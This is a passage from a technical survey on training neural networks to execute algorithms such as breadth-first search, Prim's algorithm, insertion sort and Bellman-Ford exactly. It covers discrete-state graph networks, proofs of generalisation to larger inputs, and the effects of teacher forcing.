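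At the start, only A is in the tree. The trained attention layer gives the highest state scores to the edges that leave the tree, A→B and A→C. The scalars 9 and 4 break the tie in favour of A→C. C then receives A's message and changes its state to "in the tree", and the edge between them changes to "current pointer".

That edge state activates the scalar module, which adds the edge's scalar, 4, to the scalars of all the edges leaving C. The scalar of C→D rises from 6 to 10, which is the length of the route from A to D through C. The scalar of C→A rises too, but this has no effect because A is already in the tree. The remaining steps follow the same pattern.

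| Step | Edges leading out of the tree | Edge chosen | Useful scalar update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A→B 9, A→C 4 | A→C | C→D becomes 6 + 4 = 10 |
| 2 | A→B 9, C→D 10 | A→B | B→D becomes 3 + 9 = 12 |
| 3 | C→D 10, B→D 12 | C→D | D→E becomes 5 + 10 = 15 |
| 4 | D→E 15 | D→E | None |

The network learns which edge to choose and how the states change, while the module does the addition exactly. The 2019 graph networks had to learn the addition too.

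### Training on single transitions

The network is trained with a cross-entropy loss to predict the states of all nodes and edges at the next step. The main experiments use teacher forcing, so the network learns each transition as a separate task. This suits a discrete network because a correct step produces exactly the states that the next training example would start from.

A hard choice has no useful gradient, so training uses the Gumbel softmax, the noisy approximation described earlier. The temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01 over 1,000 training steps of 32 graphs each. At test time, the network picks the option with the highest score.

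Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also trained the network on full rollouts. This could also produce perfect scores, but it was harder because early mistakes disrupted later steps. They reduced the training graphs to at most eight nodes. For algorithms with long runs, such as depth-first search, they also weighted the loss so that the network learned the transitions in the order of execution.

### Results on graphs of 1,600 nodes

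The main test used the six SALSA-CLRS tasks. The table compares the discrete network with a pointer graph network and with GIN, a graph network in which each node sums its neighbours' vectors. Scores are averages over five training runs.

| Task, 1,600 nodes | GIN, nodes correct | Pointer network, nodes correct | Pointer network, graphs correct | Discrete network, graphs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
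| Breadth-first search | 86.5% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 17.8% | 23.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | 36.9% | 84.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Prim | 43.2% | 66.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Maximal independent set | 79.2% | 98.9% | 5.2% | 100% |
| Eccentricity | – | – | 83.0% | 100% |

Eccentricity has one answer per graph, so node accuracy does not apply to it. The discrete network also scored 100% on every task at 16, 80, 160 and 800 nodes.

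On breadth-first search, the pointer network solved every graph of 16 nodes. The share of fully correct graphs fell to 88.1% at 80 nodes, 66.3% at 160 and 0.2% at 800. At 1,600 nodes, its node accuracy was 98.5%, or about 24 wrong pointers per graph.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tested the discrete network on four of these tasks with the denser 64-node graphs of CLRS-30, and it was exact on all four. On Prim's algorithm in that benchmark, Hint-ReLIC and G-ForgetNet, two of the strongest earlier networks trained with hints, had node accuracies of 88.0% and 95.2%. In a later experiment, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained one processor on all six SALSA-CLRS tasks together, with a separate discrete bottleneck for each task, and again got perfect scores.

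An ablation suggests that the discrete states are the main reason. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the discretisation, the attention network did no better than the baselines on any task, so teaching a network the steps was not enough to make it exact.

Networks with discrete states also failed to become exact when they were trained without the steps. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried training on final answers alone, using only breadth-first search because it has short runs and needs few states. They varied the size of the training graphs, the number of states, the temperature schedule and the length of training, but no network got a perfect score even on the validation data. The best networks learned to use their k node states to label nodes by distance from the source. Most of their correct pointers were in the first k layers, and beyond that distance they no longer followed the search.

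A network with a different label for every distance cannot handle distances greater than its number of labels. A network with only two node states has to reuse the same rule at every distance. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova therefore recommend using as few states as possible. They argue that, with two node states and two edge states, a perfect score on validation graphs that are varied enough would imply correct results at every size. Later networks with other designs have learned exact algorithms from answers alone.

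### Did the network need attention targets?

The loss in these experiments compares only states, so the attention layer has to learn which neighbour a node should attend to from the effect on the next states. Exact results at 1,600 nodes therefore did not require a loss on the attention weights.

The pointer states still provide strong indirect guidance for attention. In the five-node example, D can reach the source through B or C, and the reference run picks B. Just before D joins the search, B and C are both discovered, and the edges B–D and C–D are both empty. The update can distinguish the two edges only by which one carried the message, so the network can produce the correct pointer only if D attends to B.

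The maximal independent set task is a cleaner test because its targets don't identify a particular neighbour. The algorithm selects nodes so that no two are neighbours and no other node could be added. The targets are four node states (alive, waiting, in the set and dead) and include no pointers. The network was still exact on this task too.

### From a finite test to a guarantee

A finite check can rule out errors by the discrete network on untested graphs, because the result of each step depends on a small number of cases. Even if the network passed a test on a thousand graphs, it could still make an error on the next one.

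In breadth-first search, a node has two possible states, and its message can come from itself, a discovered neighbour or an undiscovered neighbour. The node update therefore has six cases, however many neighbours the node has. The edge update depends on the states of the edge and its two end nodes and on whether a message travelled in each direction, so it has at most 2⁵ = 32 cases. With five node states and four edge states, the edge update has at most 400 cases. A network that averages the messages from a node's neighbours can't be checked case by case in this way, because the average can take a different value for every combination of neighbours.

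Rodionov and Prokhorenkova illustrate the procedure with breadth-first search. The first check is that, for an undiscovered node, discovered neighbours always get higher attention scores than undiscovered ones. If so, the node receives a message from a discovered neighbour whenever it has one. The second check is to run the update on every combination of states and messages. An undiscovered node must become discovered if its message comes from a discovered neighbour and stay undiscovered otherwise. A discovered node must stay discovered, and the edge update must set and keep the right pointers.

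The initial states are correct, and the checks ensure that if the states are correct at one step, they are correct at the next. By induction, the network matches breadth-first search at every step on any graph, so the proof that breadth-first search is correct also applies to the network.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova carried out these checks on their trained networks and found that all the transitions were correct. The guarantee applies to those particular weights, so another training run would need its own check. It also depends on several conditions:

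- **Ranking the scalars.** The states must always take priority over the scalars. In the 2024 version, this holds only if the scalars are small enough. Suppose the layer subtracts scalars from scores, and an edge leading out of the tree has a state score 20 higher than an edge between two outside nodes. If their scalars are 30 and 1, the totals are −10 and −1, and the layer chooses the wrong edge. Route lengths can grow with the graph, so a margin that was sufficient in training may later be too small. The later version avoids this by giving the attention layer a yes-or-no flag for the edge with the best scalar, so only the order of the scalars matters.
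- **Arithmetic.** The scalar module must perform its operations correctly, and the computer must store the numbers precisely enough to rank them.
- **The number of steps.** The network runs for exactly as many steps as the reference algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova note that it could easily learn a state that signals the end, but they left this out for simplicity.

Supplying the number of steps matters more for some tasks than for others. Prim's algorithm adds one node at a time, so the number follows from the size of the graph. Breadth-first search takes as many steps as the distance from the starting node to the furthest node, and that distance is the starting node's eccentricity. The number of steps may therefore reveal much of the answer to the eccentricity task, though the baselines had similar help and still made errors.

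### A standard network that ignored its hints

The discrete network can carry only the states it learns from one step to the next. The standard CLRS network is also trained to predict the steps, but its continuous vectors can carry any other information too. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) examined whether this network follows the algorithm in its hints.

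In one experiment, researchers trained the official CLRS network on insertion sort with lists of 16 numbers. Over 1,000 training steps, the loss on the final answer fell quickly, but the loss on the hints (the algorithm's intermediate steps) hardly changed. The accuracy of a representative hint also stayed low at all 15 transitions.

They then applied the network's output decoder, which normally runs only at the end, to the hidden vectors after each step. In a batch of 64 lists, the decoder produced a fully sorted list for 5 of them at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10. The reference algorithm finished sorting 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15.

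Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this behaviour "rush-to-output" and interpret it as a shortcut. They point out that an early sorted list doesn't show which procedure the network uses instead. One possibility is that the network sorts in very few rounds, without inserting the numbers one by one, because it connects every number to every other. The number just before 8 in the sorted list, for example, is the largest number below 8, and a node can find it with a single maximum over all the others.

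The training run was short, and the hint loss might have fallen further with more training. Still, if a network doesn't learn the hints, an ablation that finds little difference between training with and without them is weak evidence about what step-level supervision can achieve.

### A discrete network for insertion sort

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then designed a discrete network that has to follow insertion sort one comparison at a time. It treats the list as a chain in which each position exchanges messages only with its direct neighbours. Each position holds a number and one of six states, which mark its role in the algorithm:

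- **j** is the position from which the current insertion started.
- **k** is the position of the number being inserted.
- **i** is the position just to the left of k.
- **j and k** marks the first comparison of an insertion, when both roles fall on the same position.
- **next j** is the position from which the next insertion will start.
- **Nothing** means that the position has no role at this step.

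The table shows how the network inserts the 3 into the list 2, 5, 8, 3, 9, whose first three numbers are already in order.

| Step | List | States | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 8, 3, 9 | –, –, i, j and k, next j | 8 > 3 | Swap |
| 2 | 2, 5, 3, 8, 9 | –, i, k, j, next j | 5 > 3 | Swap |
| 3 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 | i, k, –, j, next j | 2 ≤ 3 | End this insertion |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 | –, –, –, i, j and k | 8 ≤ 9 | End this insertion |

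The network does not learn to compare numbers. Each edge carries a bit that is 1 if the number at its start is larger than the one at its end. From this bit and the states of the two positions, a learned gate g decides whether a position takes over its neighbour's number:

$$s_v^{(t+1)} = \sum_{m \in N(v)} g_{mv}\, s_m^{(t)} + \Big(1 - \sum_{m \in N(v)} g_{mv}\Big)\, s_v^{(t)}$$

At test time each gate is either 0 or 1. If the gates in both directions between positions i and k are 1, the numbers at i and k swap. If all the gates into a position are 0, its number stays the same. The network therefore copies numbers exactly, without reconstructing them from a hidden vector.

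The end of an insertion is harder to handle. At step 3, the last position has to change from "next j" to "j and k", but the comparison that triggers the change happens at the other end of the list. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore added a virtual node, which collects information from all the edges through softmax attention and sends the result to every position. They used an auxiliary target to train this node to predict whether the current insertion continues or ends.

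The network trained with teacher forcing on lists of 16 random numbers between 0 and 1. In testing, it ran entirely on its own predictions.

| Correctly sorted lists | 16 numbers | 64 numbers | 128 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the virtual-node target | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the target, the states and the final positions of the numbers were also all correct. Insertion sort needs about 70 comparisons for a random list of 16 numbers and about 4,200 for a list of 128. If errors were independent, sorting nine out of ten lists of 128 correctly would require an error rate of at most about one in 40,000 steps. However, Mylonas and Spyropoulos do not report how many lists they tested or how much the results varied between training runs.

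The lower row of the table comes from a network with the same design and the same targets for the states and numbers. Its virtual node received all the information needed to detect the end of an insertion, but the network did not learn to use it. It may still have learned most transitions. Sorting a list of 16 involves 15 insertions, so a network that mishandles the end of an insertion would score zero even if it got most transitions right.

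The missing target was a single bit about the algorithm's state. To predict it reliably, the virtual node must attend to the edges between i and k, but the target did not specify those edges. In this experiment, too, exact results did not require a loss on the attention weights.

### Why the sorting result stops short of a guarantee

Softmax attention in the virtual node limits how far the insertion sort result can extend. A list of n numbers has 2(n − 1) directed edges, so a list of 16 has 30 and a list of 128 has 254. Suppose the two edges between i and k each have a score 5 higher than all the others. Together they receive 91% of the attention in a list of 16, 54% in a list of 128 and 13% in a list of 1,000.

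An edge's score depends only on two discrete states and one comparison bit, so it is bounded and the dispersion lemma applies. The discrete states can tolerate a moderately blurred signal, which may be why the network still works at size 128, but the signal will probably become too weak at some length. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's guarantee does not apply to this design because the virtual node receives a mixture of messages instead of one. Replacing the virtual node's softmax with a hard choice might solve the problem, but the paper does not test this.

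### How much of the algorithm was built in?

Both designs contain a good deal of knowledge about the algorithms they learn.

| | Graph algorithms | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The input graph; one message per node or one for the whole graph | A chain, plus a virtual node |
| States | A fixed set for each algorithm | Six roles |
| Comparisons | Built-in ranking of edge scalars | A comparison bit on every edge |
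| Changes to numbers | A separate module for sums | Copying between neighbours |
| Length of the run | True number of steps supplied | Not described |
| Learned | Which edge to choose; how states change | When to swap; how states change; when an insertion ends |

One could object that the network has very little left to learn. In breadth-first search, the node update has six cases with two possible results each, so there are only 2⁶ = 64 possible node rules. Small training graphs contain all the relevant cases many times, and a programmer could fill in the six results by hand. Mylonas and Spyropoulos accept much of this criticism. They list the chain, the comparison bits and the predefined states as limitations, and write that more structure makes execution more reliable but requires knowing more about the solution in advance.

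The networks still had to learn the transitions from examples, and having the other parts built in did not guarantee that they would. The sorting network had all the built-in parts in both conditions, but it failed completely without one additional target. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's attention layer also had to learn the right priorities for six algorithms, and a single processor could learn all six.

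The objection is persuasive about discovering algorithms, because neither network found a procedure that its designers did not already know. But the experiments test only whether gradient descent can produce a network that executes a known procedure without error on much larger inputs. They show that it can when small inputs contain every transition the network will need and the design, through its built-in parts, prevents anything else from affecting the next step.

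### Learning the states from visible actions

A recent experiment suggests that the states, at least, do not have to come from the designer. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent networks to work on an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. The training data record what a hand-designed expert program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state.

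The network has to form its own internal state, a vector h that it updates by multiplication with a matrix A. The symbol x that it reads determines which matrix it uses:

$$h_t = A[x_t]\, h_{t-1}$$

Two more sets of matrices, also selected by the symbol, turn the previous vector into scores for what to write and where to move. The highest score determines each choice.

| Task | Training traces | Longest training numbers | Longest numbers tested |
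|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

The networks reached the maximum test length on all four tasks. A network passed at a given length only if every action was correct on ten random pairs of numbers and on all pairs in which each number repeats a single digit. The repeated-digit pairs include sums with long carries, such as 999…9 + 111…1, a kind of case that random tests of the Neural GPU had missed.

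Papazov and colleagues also trained a network with 4,335 parameters to imitate a universal interpreter, a program that can run any Turing machine written on the grid. It learned from 75 traces of five machines with inputs of at most five symbols. In tests on ten tasks, including five machines it had not seen in training, it was correct up to the limit of 500 symbols.

Papazov and colleagues then extracted finite-state machines from the trained networks and proved that these machines behave exactly like the expert programs on inputs of any length. This is similar to Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's check, except that the discrete states emerge from training. For the original networks, which keep continuous vectors, the proofs also need assumptions about numerical stability, which the researchers tested but did not prove.

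The traces leave out the state that the discrete graph networks received as a target, but they still include a target for every write and every move. Because each move determines which cell the network reads next, the traces specify where to look at every step, much as a pointer does.

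## What has been proved about generalising to larger inputs?

The guarantees in the previous section come from inspecting networks after training. Other theorems state in advance which networks, training data and losses lead to correct answers on larger inputs. Some require step-level supervision, while others require only the final answer or the result of a fixed number of steps.

### Algorithmic alignment

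On inputs of bounded size, a large feedforward network can represent any function that a graph network can, but it usually learns shortest paths less well. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) explains this difference through algorithmic alignment. A network aligns with an algorithm if each of its trainable modules only has to learn a simple step.

Suppose a network has n modules and would compute the algorithm's answer if each module i computed a function f_i. Let C(f_i, ε, δ) be the number of training examples that module i needs to learn f_i with an error below ε on at least a share 1 − δ of inputs. The network then aligns with the algorithm at level M if:

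$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i, \varepsilon, \delta) \le M$$

A smaller M means better alignment. For Bellman-Ford, a graph network's module only has to learn the update at each node, whereas a single feedforward network has to learn the whole loop.

Xu and colleagues proved that a network aligned at level M can learn the algorithm from M examples, with an error of order ε. The proof assumes the modules are trained one after another, each with the correct output of its own step as the target, which is a form of step-level supervision. It also assumes small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in what the modules learn and compute. The test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the theorem is about how much data a network needs and does not cover generalisation to larger inputs.

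Xu and colleagues trained whole networks on final answers, without the step targets used in the theorem. One task was a shortest-path game for which Bellman-Ford needs seven iterations. A graph network reached 94% accuracy with four iterations and 95% with seven. The better-aligned networks also gained more from additional data, which is consistent with the theorem.

### Straight lines outside the training range

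Larger graphs often have longer paths, so a network must add distances greater than any it saw in training. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* studies how feedforward networks handle such inputs. These networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, so their output consists of linear pieces. The paper's main theorem is that as the input to a two-layer network moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and at distance t the difference is of order 1/t.

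In experiments, the output became almost linear as soon as the inputs left the training range. Suppose a network learns x² on inputs from −10 to 10 and then continues with a slope of 20. At x = 20 it outputs 300, but the right answer is 400. The continuation could be correct if the target were a straight line.

This explains why the built-in minimum matters for shortest paths. The network's update has the same form as the Bellman-Ford update:

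$$h_u = \min_{v \in N(u)} \text{MLP}(h_u, h_v, w_{vu})$$

The feedforward network (MLP) only has to learn a linear function, which adds the edge length w to the neighbour's distance.

A network that sums its messages has to compute the minimum from sums. Node D in the five-node example has routes of lengths 12 and 10. The network could add e⁻¹² and e⁻¹⁰ and take the negative logarithm, which gives 9.87, close to the minimum of 10. A ReLU network can approximate the exponential and the logarithm within its training range, but it extends both curves as straight lines beyond that range, so the result is wrong for longer distances.

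Even a linear target needs suitable training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proves that a two-layer network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough training inputs and they cover every direction from the origin. Raw shortest-path data cannot meet this condition, because distances and edge lengths are never negative. The good results on shortest paths are therefore experimental, and the paper presents its general claim about graph networks as a hypothesis.

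It proves the hypothesis for one task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node in a graph has. The proof assumes that the network has one layer and a built-in maximum, that all nodes have the same features, and that training uses only final answers. The training graphs must also vary enough in structure. Cycles alone are not enough, for instance, because every node in a cycle has two neighbours. In the shortest-path experiments, errors were largest after training on very sparse or very dense graphs.

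Both this proof and the theorem about straight lines assume infinitely wide networks trained in infinitely small steps. In this limit, called the neural tangent kernel or NTK regime, training gives the same result as kernel regression, a method whose solution has an explicit formula. In the experiments, finite networks showed the same straight-line behaviour across different widths, depths and learning rates.

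### A guarantee for Bellman-Ford

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved a guarantee for finite networks. Their graph network has a built-in minimum and L layers:

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = f^{\text{up}}\Big(\min_{u \in N(v)} f^{\text{agg}}\big(h_u^{(\ell-1)}, x_{uv}\big),\ h_v^{(\ell-1)}\Big)$$

Here x is the length of an edge, and N(v) includes v itself. Both functions are ReLU networks with m layers, and each graph-network layer has its own pair. The network learns to carry out K steps of Bellman-Ford, where K is at most L.

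A simpler case shows how a few examples can determine the rule. A one-layer network with five parameters is trained on single edges of length 2, 4, 6 and 8, and should output each edge's length as the distance to its far end. The output is flat where the large number that stands for infinity is the minimum, or where the inner ReLU outputs zero. Each of these two flat pieces gives the same answer for every length, so it can be right for at most one of the four edges. At least two edges therefore lie on a sloping piece, and a line through two correct points must return the length unchanged. In the same way, four two-edge paths determine how the network passes on a neighbour's distance.

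For K steps, the required training set consists mainly of paths with K + 1 edges, of which at most two have a length other than zero. Three further small graphs complete it. The loss is the mean absolute error in the distances plus a penalty η for every parameter that is not zero. Let R be the number of nodes in the training set that the search has reached. If the loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, and ε < η < 1/(2R(mL + mK + K)), then on every graph, whatever its size:

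$$(1 - R\varepsilon)\, x_v \;\le\; h_v \;\le\; (1 + R\varepsilon)\, x_v$$

In this bound, x_v is the exact distance after K steps and h_v is the network's output. With R = 100 and ε = 0.0001, for example, the error is at most 1%.

The proof relies on counting non-zero parameters. Bellman-Ford needs exactly mL + mK + K of them in this design, which is 10 when m, L and K are all 2. Nerem and colleagues show that no network with fewer can fit the training graphs well. One more would add η to the loss, which exceeds the permitted gap ε. Every network that meets the condition therefore has the same sparse form, and the training paths force its remaining parameters close to the values for Bellman-Ford.

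The theorem does not show that gradient descent will find such a network, as a later paper on exact learning points out. But the lowest possible loss is known, so one can check whether a trained network meets the condition. Gradient descent cannot directly minimise a count of non-zero parameters, so the experiments penalised the parameters' absolute values instead. The resulting two-layer network met the condition.

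The next table gives the average relative error on random graphs in which nodes have five neighbours on average. One pass carries out two steps of Bellman-Ford, and three passes carry out six.

| Network | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no penalty | 2.02% | 2.42% | 1.83% |
| One pass, penalty | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.35% |
| Three passes, no penalty | 6.17% | 8.81% | 9.51% |
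| Three passes, penalty | 0.22% | 0.29% | 0.41% |

Without the penalty, the error hardly changes with graph size but grows by a factor of three to five when the network makes three passes. This growth matters because each pass covers only K steps, so finding a distant node takes many passes. The theoretical bound also weakens with repetition and allows an error of 1% per pass to grow to 64% after 50 passes (1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64), although the penalised network showed no such growth over three passes.

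The guarantee also covers only distances. If two routes have lengths of 100 and 101, a 1% error in each can reverse their order and produce a wrong predecessor.

The theorem does not need supervision of every step, because no loss applies to the states between the network's layers. However, the targets are still Bellman-Ford states after K steps, and some training inputs start partway through a run. With K = 1, this amounts to training on single steps. The guarantee also depends on the built-in minimum, the sparsity penalty and the selected training graphs.

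### Choosing the training graphs

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extended this approach to other tasks, including the costs of minimum spanning trees and the knapsack problem. Their main theorem uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Suppose every possible input lies within a distance r of some training example, and the network's error on that example is e. If B is the network's Lipschitz constant and B* is the target's, then:

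$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \;\le\; B\,r + e + B^{*} r$$

With both constants equal to 2 and r = e = 0.01, the error is at most 0.05 on any input. Training keeps B small by applying a penalty when an upper estimate of B exceeds the known limit for the target.

The theorem covers graphs of every size only if every possible graph is close to some graph in a finite training set, under a suitable measure of distance. Such a set has to be constructed deliberately, because a random sample may leave gaps. The theorem requires the algorithm's output on the training examples but not its intermediate steps. For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues replaced the count of non-zero parameters with a differentiable penalty and reduced the size of the training set. They also proved that standard message-passing networks cannot learn a wide range of other algorithmic tasks, whatever the training data.

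Some training graphs can push a network towards the wrong rule. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers that predict which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve every graph whose connected parts have a diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between nodes) of at most 3ᴸ. Each layer multiplies three copies of its input table, so it can triple the length of the paths already found. With non-negative weights, no such network can solve all graphs of diameter 3ᴸ + 1.

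Gradient descent favours the path-finding rule if most training graphs are within this limit, but if many exceed it, gradient descent strengthens a shortcut that predicts a connection when both nodes have many neighbours. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on similar graphs, but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. The longest path in those chains has nine edges, which equals the two-layer limit of 3². Both kinds of transformer learned the correct rule when trained only on graphs within the limit.

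The study used no intermediate targets, so the improvement came from the data. However, each of these transformers accepts graphs with only one fixed number of nodes. The result therefore concerns unfamiliar graph shapes, not larger graphs.

### Learning single instructions exactly

Approximate distances are not enough for algorithms that work with bits, because one wrong bit can spoil the rest of a run. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) proved that a graph network can learn to execute such algorithms without error. Its feedforward networks train only on instructions for a single node, never on a graph.

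Each node stores a string of bits, with one section for its own computation and another for messages. An instruction matches a pattern in one block of the string and specifies which bits to write. For example, two instructions can compute the logical AND of two neighbouring nodes' bits. The first copies a node's bit into its message section. After the nodes have exchanged messages, the second sets the result to 1 if both bits are 1.

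The trained network then runs as follows:

1. A fixed encoding separates the possible patterns in each block, so that they do not interfere with one another.
2. An ensemble of feedforward networks, which differ only in their random starting weights, processes each node's string. The method averages their outputs.
3. A step function turns every averaged output into 0 or 1.
4. Each node keeps its computation section and adds up the message sections of its neighbours and itself.

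Adding messages would normally mix them, so each sender writes to its own slot. If every node has at most D neighbours, each node has at most D² other nodes within two steps. D² + 1 slots are therefore enough to ensure that messages arriving at the same node all use different slots.

The proof again uses the NTK regime, in which the researchers can calculate the average prediction of infinitely wide trained networks. They show that this average falls on the correct side of the threshold for every possible input. A single network deviates randomly from the average, but a large enough ensemble makes the probability of any wrong bit during the whole run as small as required. The required ensemble size grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes and iterations.

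The general theorem covers every algorithm in the LOCAL model, in which nodes compute separately and exchange messages with their neighbours in rounds. It requires fixed limits on the number of neighbours, the memory of each node and the length of messages. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues also give guarantees for four specific algorithms.

| Algorithm | Order of training set size | Limit on nodes |
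|---|---|---|
| Message flooding | lD² | None |
| Breadth-first search | lD³ | 2ˡ − 1 |
| Depth-first search | lD³ | 2ˡ − 1 |
| Bellman-Ford | lD² | 2ˡ − 1 |

Here l is the number of bits for each variable. Three of the algorithms need a unique number for each node, so they can handle at most 65,535 nodes when l is 16. Message flooding, which spreads a message through the graph, doesn't need these numbers. For Bellman-Ford, path lengths must also fit into l bits.

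The limit on neighbours excludes graphs that become denser as they grow, like the random graphs in CLRS-30. For message flooding, the required ensemble size grows with the fourth power of D, and the calculated size is already in the thousands with D or l below 10. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues could therefore test finite ensembles only on message flooding. On all trees with seven nodes, these ensembles reached perfect accuracy with fewer networks than the theory requires. The researchers also checked the instructions for all four algorithms, but correct instructions do not show that finite networks can learn them.

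Supervision matters more here than in the Bellman-Ford theorem because the training set contains every instruction the algorithm uses. The architecture is also essential. In tests on complete graphs with 3 to 15 nodes, the full design stayed exact, but accuracy fell as the graphs grew when the researchers removed the encoding or the step function, or applied the step function only after adding the messages. These tests used the exact infinite-width prediction, so a small ensemble was not the cause of the drop.

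### Written steps and concentrated attention

Language models can also write out intermediate steps before a final answer, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies this on a task that applies a chain of actions to a starting state. For example, suppose six states, numbered 0 to 5, are arranged in a circle. In the input, x₁ is two places after x₀, x₂ is five places after x₁, and x₀ = 1. The network should write x₁ = 3 and then x₂ = 2.

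Each written answer is a training target, and training uses teacher forcing. To write the next answer, the network must read the latest answer and the statement with the next action. No loss specifies where to attend, but the network can find both because the same variable name, such as x₁, appears in each.

The theorem concerns a transformer with one layer and no information about positions. Training first fits the feedforward part to apply one action, then freezes that part and trains the attention on chains of two actions. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as with steps around a circle, the trained network provably solves much longer chains too, up to a length of order dᶜ, where d is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

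Attention is the only part that longer inputs affect, because the feedforward part always applies one action to one state. Let ε₂ be the share of attention that goes to irrelevant statements on chains of two actions. Leaving out constant factors, the proof bounds this share on chains of length L by:

$$\varepsilon_L \;\le\; \frac{L}{L + 1/\varepsilon_2}$$

If ε₂ = 0.001, the bound is 1% for 10 actions, 9% for 100 and 50% for 1,000. If ε₂ = 0.01, it reaches 50% at 100 actions. Under the theorem, training makes ε₂ as small as order 1/dᶜ, so a larger vocabulary allows longer chains. The range is still finite for any one trained network, as the dispersion theorem suggests.

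The guarantee is much weaker when the actions are all permutations of the states. With five states, 24 of the 120 permutations send state 1 to state 3. If the correct action is one of these 24 and the network attends to a wrong statement containing another, it still writes the right answer, so the loss does little to correct its attention. Huang and colleagues prove only that the share of attention on irrelevant statements falls to a small constant, which is low enough for the network to solve chains twice as long as those in training. The theorem leaves open whether such networks can solve even longer chains.

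The number of these harmless mistakes cannot be the whole explanation, because a random statement gives the right next state almost as often with steps around a circle of six (one time in six) as with permutations of five states (one time in five). In the proof, the feedforward part also differs between the two tasks. When it is trained on permutations, it learns features of unequal strength for actions and states, which makes it harder for attention to balance the two items it must read.

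The theorem relies on several assumptions that separate it from ordinary training: the vocabulary size tends to infinity, most of the attention matrix stays fixed at zero, and the outputs have an upper limit. Most language models also differ in having many layers and using position information. The experiments relaxed some of these conditions with a one-layer, two-head transformer, which was trained on chains of five actions and had to continue from its own answers in testing. It was nearly perfect on chains of up to 160 steps around a circle of six states, but did much worse on long chains of permutations of five states.

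Huang and colleagues extended the range for permutations by training the network on its own answers to longer examples. They proved that a network trained on chains of one length can produce correct answers for chains twice as long, which serve as training data for the next round. In the experiment, they trained on chains of 5, 10, 20 and 40 actions in turn, supplying correct answers only for the first length. The final network matched the results for the circle on chains of up to 160 actions.

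## Where do networks trained on every step still break down?

Most networks that learn an algorithm from its steps do not meet the conditions for these guarantees. They keep continuous hidden vectors, and their training graphs come from a benchmark's random generator. Blurred attention and accumulated small errors cause some of their failures on larger inputs. Other failures appear only when a network runs on its own outputs, or on graphs deeper or denser than the training graphs.

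### Errors that teacher forcing hides

Under teacher forcing, every training step starts from a correct state. The training loss therefore measures the error of single steps, but not how one error affects the next. Suppose a network that computes distances adds an error of 0.01 at every step, and any error already in its input grows by 10%. In a rollout, the error after each step is then:

$$e_{t+1} = 1.1\, e_t + 0.01$$

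Teacher forcing removes the error from earlier steps before each new step, so the training error stays at 0.01 however long the run is. In a rollout, where the network takes its own outputs as inputs, the error reaches 0.36 after 16 steps and about 44 after 64.

*Professor Forcing* (2016) addressed this mismatch in recurrent networks that generate sequences. A second network learned to tell teacher-forced runs from free-running ones, and the generating network learned to make its hidden vectors and outputs indistinguishable between the two.

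For algorithms, Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, took the simpler approach of removing teacher forcing. The original CLRS baselines needed it because the loss could otherwise grow without limit on algorithms with numerical hints. Ibarz and colleagues kept training stable by limiting gradient size and starting with smaller weights for numerical hints. They also fed back probabilities instead of hard choices, so that gradients could pass through the predicted hints.

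When Ibarz and colleagues restored teacher forcing, accuracy at 64 items fell markedly on the sorting algorithms and on Kruskal's algorithm, which builds a minimum spanning tree by adding edges in order of weight. Accuracy rose on naive string matching, which looks for a pattern at every position of a text. They also trained one network on all thirty algorithms and undid their improvements one at a time. Restoring teacher forcing caused the largest drop. With all the improvements, separate networks for each algorithm averaged 76.0%, compared with 52.3% for the best earlier design, but more varied training data and a new architecture also contributed to this gain.

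Teacher forcing is harmless if the network removes small errors before the next step. In the example above, if all distances are whole numbers and the network rounds its predictions, the error of 0.01 disappears. The discrete states of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova have the same effect.

### Nodes marked as reached too early

Training on a network's own predictions does not expose every error either. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained a network for breadth-first search this way, and some runs produced networks that reproduced every hint but went wrong late in long searches.

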